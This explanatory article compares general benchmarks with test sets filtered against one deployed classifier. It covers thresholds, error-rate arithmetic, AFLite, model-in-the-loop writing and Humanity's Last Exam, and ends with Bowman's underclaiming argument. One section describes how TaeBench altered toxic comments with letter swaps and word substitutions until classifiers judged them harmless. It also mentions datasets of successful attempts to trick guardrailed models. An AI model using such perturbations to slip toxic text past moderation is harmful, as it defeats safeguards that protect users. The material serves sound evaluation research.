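# Benchmarks built against one deployed classifier, and how they differ from general test sets

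## General test sets and tests aimed at one classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a content-moderation filter marks comments as hateful or acceptable, and a safety guardrail does much the same with messages between a user and a language model. People usually test a classifier on a benchmark, a collection of examples for which someone has already decided the correct answers, called gold labels.

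People can build a benchmark from examples that represent a task as a whole, or from examples chosen to expose the mistakes of one deployed classifier. Both produce similar tables of percentages, but the same score can mean different things. A filter that misses 60% of the hateful comments in a broad sample performs very badly, while one that misses 60% of comments chosen because it had trouble with them may still be a good filter.

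### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give an item a score before they classify it. OpenAI's moderation service for software developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or self-harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. The flag depends on a threshold, the score above which the tool flags an item. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. Both emails go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

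A tool with two possible verdicts can go wrong in two ways. Suppose an invented moderation filter, with its threshold at 0.5, reads 1,000 comments, of which 200 are hateful according to the gold labels:

| | Hateful comments | Acceptable comments |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 160 | 40 |
| Filter lets through | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The false negative rate is the share of hateful comments that the filter lets through, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that it flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Many papers report recall, the share of harmful items that the tool catches, which is one minus the false negative rate, or 80% here. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 92%, but this makes the filter look better than it is, because a program that never flagged anything would reach 80% on the same comments.

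According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that screen reasoning models, a guardrail with a high false negative rate leaves users exposed to unsafe content, while one with a high false positive rate blocks a lot of safe content and makes the product worse to use. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail for one local linguistic context, reports from field experience that false positives also raise maintenance costs.

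Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the owner of the invented filter raises the threshold to 0.8, the filter might catch only 120 of the hateful comments and wrongly flag only 8 of the acceptable ones. With the same model, the false negative rate would double to 40% and the false positive rate would drop to 1%. Two websites that rent the same moderation service can therefore have different error rates if they set different thresholds. The model can also change. OpenAI warns customers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, and that rules which rely on the scores may need recalibration. So "the tool under test" has to mean a specific version of a deployed classifier at a specific threshold.

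Testers cannot always choose the threshold. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a multi-domain guardrail dataset, reports only yes-or-no results because several commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, give customers no score. Guardrails that are language models output a word such as "unsafe" based on a fixed internal threshold. The *TWGuard* team instead calculated a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its answer.

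### Every rate is an average over some set

The 20% in the example is an average over 200 hateful comments, and those comments need not be equally hard. Say that 150 of them are open abuse, of which the filter misses 15, and 50 are veiled insults, of which it misses 25. Its miss rate is then 10% on open abuse and 50% on veiled insults. In general, if *w* stands for the share of the set that belongs to each kind of item and *m* for the tool's miss rate on that kind, then

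false negative rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

which here gives 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20. Now let someone assemble another 200 hateful comments with the proportions reversed, 50 open and 150 veiled. The same filter at the same threshold scores 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.40. The miss rates on each kind are facts about the tool, but the shares are up to whoever builds the set, and by varying them the builder can obtain any figure between 10% and 50%. The same arithmetic holds for false positives.

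A deployed classifier's error rates can vary widely from one general test set to another. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of five commercial moderation services on four public hate speech datasets. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, had a false negative rate of 20.6% on HateXplain, a set of short and mostly explicit posts, and 75.4% on ToxiGen, where language models generated much of the text and the hate is mostly implicit. Its false positive rate was 42.3% on HateXplain but 1.2% on ToxiGen. Perspective did well on both measures on the longer comments of the Civil Comments dataset, with a false negative rate of 20.9% and a false positive rate of 3.3%.

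Not all of this spread comes from the mixture of easy and hard items. The datasets rest on different definitions of hate speech, so a comment that counts as an error in one might have counted as a correct verdict in another. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that threshold settings caused some of the misclassifications. Still, it makes little sense to ask which of these figures is Perspective's "real" error rate until someone says what comments the service is supposed to handle. (The question will soon be historical in this instance, since Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.)

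*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A simple average over the benchmark's questions estimates either, but the uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the questions are only a selection from that population. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence doesn't show whether they differ on the wider population. This all assumes that there is a wider population that the benchmark's questions resemble, which depends on how they were chosen.

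### Three kinds of test

A general benchmark is a test set meant to represent a task and assembled without reference to any one tool's errors. Its builders typically draw it from a larger body of data. As *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out, each type of item then appears in the test about as often as it does in that larger body. If one comment in a hundred there contains a double negative, about one in a hundred test items will.

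A functional test is a small group of examples that checks one named ability. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers write short tests for single pieces of a program. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language models under the name "minimum functionality test". These tests use simple labelled examples, often made in bulk by filling words into a template. The number of examples does not depend on how often the behaviour comes up in ordinary use.

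A targeted benchmark is built to expose the weaknesses of one classifier. Its builders may run a large pool of examples through the classifier and keep those it gets wrong, or ask people to write new examples while watching the classifier's answers. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes the purest version as a test set of examples "that some target system gets wrong".

Functional tests and targeted benchmarks are easy to confuse, because one tool may do very badly on a functional test. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of functional tests for hate speech detectors, included 133 non-hateful sentences that negate a hateful statement, along the lines of "No [group] deserves to die". Perspective got only 5 of them right (3.8%). Someone who saw only this result might think the sentences were written to make Perspective fail.

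Röttger and colleagues did not use any classifier's answers to decide which sentences to keep in their test suite. They listed 59 abilities, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept the 29 that they could test on single English texts with an uncontroversial gold label. They then wrote the cases, mostly from templates, and had five annotators check each one. They discarded cases on which the annotators disagreed too much, along with the other cases from the same templates. Two research models did almost as badly as Perspective on the negated sentences, with 12.8% and 12.0% correct. The suite also includes tests that Perspective passed without error, such as the one on direct threats, which would have been left out of a set built to make Perspective fail.

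If a tester had instead written several hundred negated statements, run them all through Perspective, and kept only the 133 that it wrongly flagged, the result would be a targeted benchmark, even though most of the sentences could be word for word the same. Perspective's failure rate on it would be 100%, however well it had handled the discarded sentences. The 96.2% failure rate on the set that Röttger and colleagues built was a finding, and it could have been 10%. Readers therefore need to know how the examples were selected to tell which kind of test they are looking at, because the sentences and scores aren't enough.

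The published tables in *Beyond Accuracy* show how easily a general test set can turn into one selected for classifiers' errors. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment analysers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative, on sentences such as "It isn't a lousy customer service". In late 2019 Google's tool failed on 54.2% of them, Amazon's on 29.4% and Microsoft's on 18.8%. The test sentences were not chosen based on any tool's errors. But the examples printed beside the figures are all sentences that at least one model got wrong, according to the table's caption. A reader who used those examples as a test set would be using sentences selected for model errors, perhaps without noticing.

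Some test sets fall between the two kinds. A tester might hear that a certain filter handles negation badly, write a new batch of negated sentences, and keep all of them whatever the filter does. This set is targeted by the definition above, since one tool's weakness decided what to test. But the filter's failure rate is still some evidence of how it handles negated sentences of that sort, because nobody removed the easy ones. HateCheck is also close to the border between general and targeted sets, since it tests negation partly because of published analyses of what detectors get wrong.

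### The questions that each kind can address

People often confuse how often a tool errs on a task with whether it has a particular weakness. Measuring how often it errs requires a general benchmark, because the error rate depends on the proportions in which different items occur. Those proportions hardly matter when testing for a weakness, which requires enough clear examples of the suspected type. A functional test or a targeted benchmark can supply them. The invented filter misses half of all veiled insults, but nobody could tell this from its overall error rate of 20%. Nor could anyone calculate the 20% from the filter's performance on veiled insults without knowing how common they are.

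A recent example of the general approach is the evaluation of AprielGuard, a guardrail model from the software company ServiceNow. Kasundra, Praharaj, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, tested it on eleven public datasets of safety risks, with 44,699 items in total, and ten public datasets of attacks, such as attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, with 18,073 items. They ran rival guardrails from Meta, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team on the same datasets. Across the safety datasets, AprielGuard in its standard mode missed 11% of harmful items overall (a recall of 0.89) and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Its miss rate varied by dataset and was 1%, 3% and 12% on three that contain only harmful prompts.

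The overall figure depends on the mix of datasets behind it. Two closely related datasets of conversations, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, supply 30,065 of the 44,699 safety items, so they account for two thirds of the overall figure if it pools all the items. Not every dataset in the suite is a broad sample, either. One of the attack datasets comes from Gandalf, an online game in which players tried to trick a language model, and it contains only the attempts that succeeded. The set was therefore selected against the game's model but not against AprielGuard, which caught 91% of the attempts and whose errors played no part in the selection. Whether a test set is general or targeted thus depends on the tool being tested.

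OpenAI evaluates its own moderation model in a similar way. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists results on public data for each category of harm, using a measure that summarises performance over all thresholds. Scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. The document dates from June 2026, but its evaluations cover only datasets that existed when the model came out in September 2024.

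General benchmarks and the two narrower kinds of test differ most obviously in scale. The general suite for AprielGuard has more than 60,000 items, while HateCheck's functional test for negated hate has 133. The tests also differ in authorship, meaning who wrote or chose the examples, what those people knew about the tool and what they stood to gain. Authorship can matter for general benchmarks too. Kasundra and colleagues, who developed AprielGuard, also built their own test, on tasks in which a model works through several steps and calls other software. They had trained AprielGuard on tasks of this type. Its recall on the test's safety items was 0.77, while the IBM guardrail that did best on the public safety sets had a recall of 0.90 on those sets and 0.28 on these items. Finally, the tests differ in validity, which is how far a score supports the particular claim that someone draws from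 it. Perspective's 128 errors on 133 negated sentences are strong evidence that it could not handle negated hate in 2020, but very weak evidence about how many ordinary comments it was wrongly flagging at the time.

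## How examples are filtered against the tool under test

The most direct way to build a targeted benchmark is to run a large pool of labelled examples through the tool under test and keep the ones it misclassifies. For the invented moderation filter in the previous section, the benchmark would be the 80 comments out of 1,000 that the filter got wrong.

This method collects mistakes in the gold labels along with mistakes by the tool. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 comments have the wrong gold label, and that the tool judged 18 of them correctly. Its verdicts on those 18 differ from the gold labels, so they look like errors and the comments go into the benchmark. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% in the pool to 22.5% in the benchmark, so anyone who filters this way needs to recheck the labels afterwards.

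Direct filtering also needs many difficult examples, since a good classifier makes few errors on ordinary ones. Most of the procedures below produce such examples. They also use different filtering models, the models whose answers determine which examples stay in the set. The filtering model can be the tool under test, but many builders use one or more substitutes.

### Keeping the errors of several models

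Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, filtered their examples against three models at once. They wanted to audit language models for social bias using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer in their test is always "neither", because each hypothesis is a generalisation about a group, such as women or Muslims, that the premise doesn't justify. An existing test of this kind, BBNLI, had become too easy, with the four models in the study getting about 95% of it right.

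The team blanked out words in the old hypotheses and had a language model suggest 20 replacements for each blank. They then ran the new hypotheses through three of the four models and kept an example if at least one got it wrong. This left 5,239 different hypotheses. One researcher spent about 16 hours reading them and threw out 28%, mostly because they no longer expressed a stereotype. Finally, the team added a version of each example with the social group swapped, such as "men" for "women".

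The four models averaged 57.5% on the finished set of 12,860 examples. The average is well above zero because only one of the three filtering models had to get an example wrong for it to be included. ELECTRA, one of those three, got 33.8% right, while every other model got at least 60.2%. The fourth model, ALBERT, was held out of the filtering but still scored only 68.9%, so many of the examples that the filtering models got wrong were difficult for ALBERT too.

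### Swapping easy wrong answers for harder ones

In a multiple-choice test, builders can keep the question and replace only the wrong answers. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) did this and named the method adversarial filtering. Researchers now use the term for any procedure that removes the examples a filtering model gets right. In each of *SWAG*'s 113,000 questions, the test-taker reads a description of a moment from a video and picks which of four endings comes next. For example, a woman who sits down at a piano on stage probably sets her fingers on the keys.

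The right endings came from real video captions, but a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier might therefore learn to spot the machine's style and pick the right ending without using the described scene at all. To prevent this, Zellers and colleagues generated 1,023 wrong endings for each scene and chose among them as follows:

1. Assign each scene a provisional set of nine wrong endings.
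2. Split the scenes at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the training scenes to tell right endings from wrong ones.
4. In the test scenes, find the easy wrong endings, which are those that the classifier scores below the right ending. Replace two of them per scene with unused endings that it scores higher.
5. Make a new random split and repeat until the results settle.

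The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as the length of an ending or the pattern of common words in it. Its accuracy dropped from about 60% to nearly chance. To save time, the team used just one of the four models for the first 100 rounds, which was not enough to bring down their combined accuracy. Slightly different models could still distinguish endings that one model could not tell apart by style.

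Crowd workers then saw the real ending of each scene mixed in with five of the surviving machine-written ones. They ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time, and the team used only those cases for the test questions. People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, while the best models of 2018 scored below 60%. The team built the filtering models only to find stylistic clues so that it could remove them from the test, and did not aim SWAG at any deployed tool.

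### AFLite: scoring each example for predictability

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, examined a method called AFLite that works on any labelled dataset and not only on multiple-choice questions. An example counts as too easy if simple classifiers that were trained on other examples nearly always get it right. The procedure runs like this:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to convert every remaining example into a list of numbers.
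2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier on the first part and record its predictions on the second. Do this *m* times with new splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the *k* examples with the highest scores, but only if their scores reach a threshold *τ*.
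5. Go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen beforehand.

As a formula, the score of example *i* is

*p*(*i*) = (correct held-out predictions for *i*) / (all held-out predictions for *i*)

Suppose six invented comments are split at random eight times, each time into three training and three held-out comments. Every comment is held out four times, the threshold is 0.75, and each round removes at most two comments.

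| Comment | Gold label | Correct predictions | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You people are vermin" | hateful | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | removed |
| B: "Thanks, lovely photo" | acceptable | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | removed |
| C: "Go back where you came from" | hateful | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | stays for now |
| D: "Funny how they always end up rich" | hateful | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | stays |
| E: "Nobody deserves to be called vermin" | acceptable | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | stays |
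| F: "See you at the match on Sunday" | hateful (a labelling mistake) | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | stays |

Comment C reaches the threshold, but A and B score higher and fill the two places. In a larger dataset, a second round would follow with new classifiers trained only on the surviving comments, and C's score could go up or down.

The six scores average 0.58, which is also the accuracy of the simple classifiers on held-out comments. Le Bras and colleagues show that this accuracy is always a sum of contributions from single examples. Finding the hardest subset of the dataset would require comparing every possible subset, and there are far too many. Removing the examples with the largest contributions, a few at a time, approximates that subset with little computation.

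Comment F is mislabelled, yet it has the lowest score and is therefore the least likely to be removed. The score cannot distinguish a hard example from a mislabelled one. Le Bras and colleagues did find that AFLite removed most of the examples whose labels they had deliberately reversed in an artificial dataset. But those examples all carried an artificial clue as well, so AFLite may treat ordinary labelling mistakes differently.

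The artificial data provide better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. In these data, 75% of the examples had an extra feature that let a simple classifier guess the label, and AFLite removed most of those examples. The task was then hard again for the simple classifier, but a more flexible one could still solve it. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, AFLite cut the number of examples from 550,000 to 182,000. Model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while human accuracy stayed high.

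AFLite would be difficult to use against a commercial moderation service. It requires the model's internal representation of each text, which is a list of numbers, but customers of such services get only a score or a verdict. A builder could use representations from a different model, but the examples left after filtering would then be hard for classifiers built on that model and not necessarily for the service.

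### Writing examples against a live model

In model-in-the-loop writing, people write new examples while a model classifies each attempt. An example counts if the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method to collect a natural language inference dataset in three rounds. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, and was asked for a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After every attempt, the writer saw the probability the model assigned to each label. Writers continued until the model made an error or they ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten in the later ones).

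Two other people then checked every apparent error, and a third checked it if they disagreed. The team discarded the example if the checkers and the writer still could not agree. Only confirmed errors went into the test sets. Examples that the model got right went into the training data for the next model, so that each round began with a stronger model.

| Round | Filtering model | Apparent errors, share of all examples | Confirmed errors, share of all examples | Average tries per passage |
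|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model, with training data from round 1 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several copies of RoBERTa, with training data from rounds 1 and 2 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

In the first round, 38% of the apparent errors failed the human check, compared with 51% in the second and third rounds. The share rose because confirmed errors fell by more than half as the models improved, from 18.3% of all examples to between 8% and 9%, while apparent errors that failed the check fell only from 11.4% to about 9%. The better the filtering model, the larger the share of its apparent errors that may be someone else's mistake rather than the model's. A team that builds a targeted benchmark for a very accurate classifier can therefore expect to discard much of what it collects.

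The BERT model necessarily scored 0% on the first test set. The RoBERTa models scored 19.3% and 20.4% on theirs, because the team had switched at random between several copies and an error by one copy was not always an error by the others. Both figures are still below the 33% expected from random guessing, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses common to that type of model. The team had used several copies to keep writers from exploiting the quirks of a single one. That would be the wrong choice for a targeted benchmark, whose builder wants to find the quirks of one tool.

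Writers also learn about the model as they go. A later analysis of the dataset, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), suggests that they start by trying many kinds of reasoning and end up with the kinds that are especially hard for the model. If a model has trouble with numbers, the test set may fill up with questions about numbers. Retraining the model between rounds should shift the writers' attention to something else. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares updating the model after each round with keeping it fixed, over many rounds. A test of one version of a deployed tool needs a fixed model, so the builder has to watch for questions that narrow to the tool's known weaknesses.

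### Altering texts automatically

Programs can produce far more examples than human writers. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) took toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and Twitter that a toxicity classifier recognised as toxic, then ran 25 programs that changed the texts until the classifier labelled them harmless. Some programs swapped or deleted letters, some replaced words with similar ones, and some did both. For the filtering, the team used three classifiers they had built themselves as stand-ins for the commercial tools they wanted to test later.

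Many of the altered texts were useless. Replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead" leaves an insult intact, but one program turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots" into a remark about "capable geeks". A classifier that lets the second text through has made no error. The team removed duplicates, then texts with bad grammar, then texts that a trained model classified as unnatural. Finally, they kept a text only if two other models both classified it as toxic. After each step, human annotators checked a random sample of 200 texts.

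| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to people | Natural, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.53% | 79.63% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.78% | 81.63% |
| Bad grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.71% | 80.90% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 87.97% | 85.25% |
| Texts judged non-toxic removed | 264,672 | 94.17% | 85.99% |

Most of the texts removed were duplicates, and only the last step changed the share of toxic texts by more than a percentage point. Each share was estimated from a sample of 200 texts, with a margin of error of roughly three to four percentage points, so the total gain of 5.64 points could be much smaller or larger. If the final share of 94.17% is about right, some 15,000 texts in the finished set are not toxic, and a tool that correctly lets them through will be marked wrong.

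The last step was also wasteful. Going by the human samples, about 353,000 of the 401,782 texts were toxic before this step, and about 249,000 toxic texts remained after it. The two judging models therefore discarded roughly 100,000 toxic texts to remove about 33,000 harmless ones. One of these models, a prompted language model called Mistral, was right only 76% of the time in the team's own tests. The discarded toxic texts may well have included some of the best-disguised ones, so automatic label checks can remove the hard examples that a builder would most like to keep.

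The filtering used none of the commercial or public tools that Zhu and colleagues later tested. On the texts from Wikipedia, the tools' miss rates ranged from 8.94% for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails to 77.22% for Meta's Llama Guard.

### Searching for questions with a language model

A more recent method has language models invent the examples as well. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, look for questions that a chatbot answers differently depending on the user's sex, race or religion. In one, a male or female company founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares. The tools under test are chatbots, not classifiers, but the filtering rule is unusually explicit.

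One language model writes the questions. The target model answers each version of a question three times, and a judge model rates the answers. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 for the strength of the bias (*B*), for how relevant the user's group is to the question (*R*), and for how openly the answer acknowledges the bias (*A*). It also gives a score from 0 to 1 for refusing to answer one of the groups (*F*). The question's overall score, which Staab and colleagues call its fitness, is

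fitness = *B* × (1 − *R*/5) × (1 − *A*/5) × (1 − *F*/2)

and the threshold is 1.8. Suppose that the bias is moderate (*B* = 3), the user's group has no relevance to the question (*R* = 1), the answer never mentions the bias (*A* = 1), and the model refuses nobody. The fitness is then 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92, and the question passes. If the model flatly refuses to answer one group, the fitness cannot exceed 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6. The benchmark thus leaves out questions that lead to complete refusals, although some people would regard these as a form of bias too.

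The writing model uses the questions that pass as examples for the next round, in which it writes new questions, revises old ones, and tries more on subjects that have worked well. Staab and colleagues ran this search against five target models, with about 50 questions per model for each of the three attributes, and then cut the collection by hand to about 400. They scored nine other models on the remaining questions to avoid putting any competitor at a disadvantage. At least one of the nine gave a biased answer to more than 65% of the questions about sex.

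### Screening questions for general exams

Builders of general capability tests have borrowed these methods because leading language models get nearly full marks on older tests. The best-known case is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and human reviewers saw a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Every question was tested on GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and questions without images were also tested on two more OpenAI models.

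The system logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. The process partly resembled model-in-the-loop writing, because the organisers encouraged contributors to adjust a question, for example by adding answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. A single question could therefore account for several attempts.

The journal *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). By then models had improved a great deal. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces a table of results from Scale AI dated 1 May 2026, which gives the later scores here:

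| Developer | Screening models, with their scores on the finished exam | Later model, with its score in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 2.7%; o1: 8.0% | GPT-5.4 Pro: 44.3% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 4.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 46.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.1% | Claude Opus 4.7: 36.2% |

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In September 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. The leading model scores about 80% on it, but this score is for a different set of questions, so it does not continue the series in the table.

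The screening partly caused the low early scores, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. But models that had no part in the screening also did badly. xAI's Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 6.6%. The questions were evidently hard for the models of early 2025 in general.

### What a builder has to decide and report

A builder has to choose the filtering model and should name its exact version and any threshold. A hateful comment that a moderation tool scores at 0.6 is left out of the benchmark if the threshold is 0.5 but included if the threshold is 0.8. If the builder publishes the tool's score for every item in the pool, others can work out what the benchmark would contain at a different threshold.

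The number of runs per example matters when the filtering model's answers vary. One run is enough for a conventional classifier, which normally returns the same verdict for the same text, but a language model may answer differently each time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *q* on each run, and the filter keeps the question only when the model fails all *r* independent runs, the filter keeps it with probability (1 − *q*)^*r*. For a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time, this is 70% with one run, 34% with three and 3% with ten. Phan and colleagues give this kind of variation between runs as the reason models scored above zero on questions chosen to defeat them.

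The filter needs an exact definition of failure, particularly when it uses several models. Baldini and colleagues required one error from three models, whereas Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, required every model to fail on short-answer questions. The paper describes the rule for multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one place the models must do worse on average than random guessing, and in another at most one model may be right. For a five-choice question with an image, which only four models attempted, one correct model gives an average of 25%, above the 20% expected from guessing. The question therefore fails under the first rule and passes under the second. The builders of a classifier benchmark must also choose whether to collect harmful items the classifier missed, acceptable items it wrongly flagged, or both.

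Builders also differ in what they do with the examples that the filtering model solves. AFLite discards the most predictable ones, while Nie and colleagues moved solved examples into the training data. Humanity's Last Exam dropped questions that models solved during screening, but kept those that a model solved later, when the finished exam was scored. The paper describes this as preferable to stricter filtering and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. If a builder discards solved examples, the number discarded is worth publishing. With the invented filter, readers can calculate the 8% error rate on the pool only if they know that the 80 comments came from a pool of 1,000.

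After the filtering, somebody has to check the labels, and the strictness of the check affects which examples remain. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* had at least three workers label each example and kept it only if all three agreed. This rule removes more mistakes than the majority rule in *Adversarial NLI*, but probably also more examples that are correct and difficult. The time available for checking matters too. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. Later audits, which allowed the question writers to reply, put expert disagreement with the published answers at 15.4% for the public set and about 18% for a sample from biology, chemistry and health. When Phan and colleagues counted every question on which at least one reviewer dissented, the figure for that sample rose to 25%.

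## What a failure rate on selected examples means

Suppose the owner of the invented moderation filter builds a targeted benchmark from the 80 comments it got wrong out of 1,000, after rechecking their labels and finding them all correct. The filter scores 0% on this benchmark, although it was right about 92% of the 1,000 comments. It would also have scored 0% if it had misclassified 8 comments or 800.

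Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, built a general argument on this point in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He repeated it in a keynote talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022). The argument goes as follows:

1. If a test set contains only examples that a certain system got wrong, that system's accuracy on the set is zero.
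2. Anyone can build such a set against any system that makes errors, however few.
3. This includes people. Many gold labels in language tasks record a judgement call, so even a careful and well-qualified annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority. A set made of those cases would give that annotator 0%.
4. A strong system, a weak system and a competent person can therefore all score zero on sets built against them, so the score doesn't measure ability.

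Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". For example, the BERT model that Nie and colleagues used in their first round of question writing scored 0% on that round's test set and 91.3% on SNLI, an ordinary test of the same task.

Bowman thinks the method is promising for collecting training data and for analysing how a model behaves. He objects to using the collected failures as a fixed test set.

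### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is true by definition, but only for the exact system used to select the examples. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to write questions about short passages and kept those that a model answered wrongly, doing this separately for three models. They then retrained each model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training examples, and tested the copies on the questions that the original had answered wrongly.

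| Model | Ordinary questions answered exactly | Own test set, original model | Own test set, average of retrained copies | How often workers beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 65.5% | 0% | 11.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT | 82.7% | 0% | 18.9% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 86.9% | 0% | 16.1% | 44.0% |

A vendor that retrained its classifier this way could see its score rise from 0% to 19% without improving anything. But the copies still got more than 80% of the questions wrong, so most of the failures were not specific to one training run.

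The second premise is also true, but it leaves out how hard the builder had to search. All three models score zero on their own test sets, yet the workers beat BiDAF much more often than RoBERTa, and their success rates rank the models in the same order as ordinary questions do. Nie and colleagues also treat the share of written examples that a model gets wrong as a useful measure of its quality, provided the writers and passage difficulty stay the same. Effort is a rough measure, though, since workers spent longer on average on a batch of questions against BERT (722 seconds) than against the stronger RoBERTa (686 seconds). Still, the record of attempts is worth publishing because it contains information about ability that the final score lacks.

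The third premise holds for individuals but not for people as a group. If the gold label is the majority verdict of a panel, one member can score 0% on a suitably chosen set, but the majority can't. People also don't score zero on sets built against models. In *Beat the AI*, a randomly chosen non-expert gave exactly the expected answer to between 58.7% and 63.9% of the questions, depending on which of the three test sets was used. The premise still helps Bowman's argument, because nobody would conclude from one annotator's 0% that the annotator can't read, and the same inference is no better when the test-taker is a model.

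The conclusion follows for a system's score on a set of its own failures, but it is less clear-cut for sets with weaker selection, such as those AFLite produces by removing examples that simple classifiers can easily predict. Bowman grants that this method avoids a guaranteed score of zero, but points out that it can still distort absolute scores by any amount. A model that gets 62% on such a set can handle many of the remaining examples, but nobody can convert that score into an accuracy on ordinary text without knowing more about the selection.

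### What a set of failures proves

Each confirmed failure proves that a specific version of the tool, at a specific threshold, gets a specific input wrong. Sometimes this is all a tester needs. If a vendor claims that its filter never flags a statement defending a minority group, one confirmed counterexample refutes the claim, whatever the overall error rate. A developer can also look for a common cause among the failures.

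A filter that classifies 98% of negated sentences correctly still scores 0% on those in a benchmark built only from its mistakes, and a reader could easily conclude that it can't handle negation. Bowman found this kind of error in published research, including a paper that cites the results of Nie and colleagues as evidence that language models ignore negation.

To show that a tool is weak on a whole type of input, a tester has to count the successes as well as the failures. HateCheck's test of negated hate does this. A builder who has already filtered a pool can get the same information by counting the negated sentences among the discarded items.

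### Underclaiming

Bowman uses "underclaiming" to mean making systems look significantly less capable than they are. One way to do this is to misread scores on selected examples, and another is to cite old failures as if they applied to current systems.

The same danger arises with the more recent Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues write in their abstract that leading models' low accuracy highlights a "significant gap" between the models and human experts. The screening models' scores are poor evidence for this gap, and a reader who didn't know about the screening would overestimate how strongly the results as a whole support it.

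Bowman worries that researchers who exaggerate a system's failures will lose the trust of the company that runs it. They may be tempted to exaggerate in order to stop a harmful deployment, but the company can see for itself that the system works well enough for its purposes. Once it stops trusting the researchers, it may also ignore them when they correctly say that the system is biased. The owner of the invented filter could easily dismiss a report that the filter "fails on 100% of test comments", because the owner can see from the logs that it does not always fail. The owner might then also dismiss the true and much more useful finding that the filter misses half of all veiled insults.

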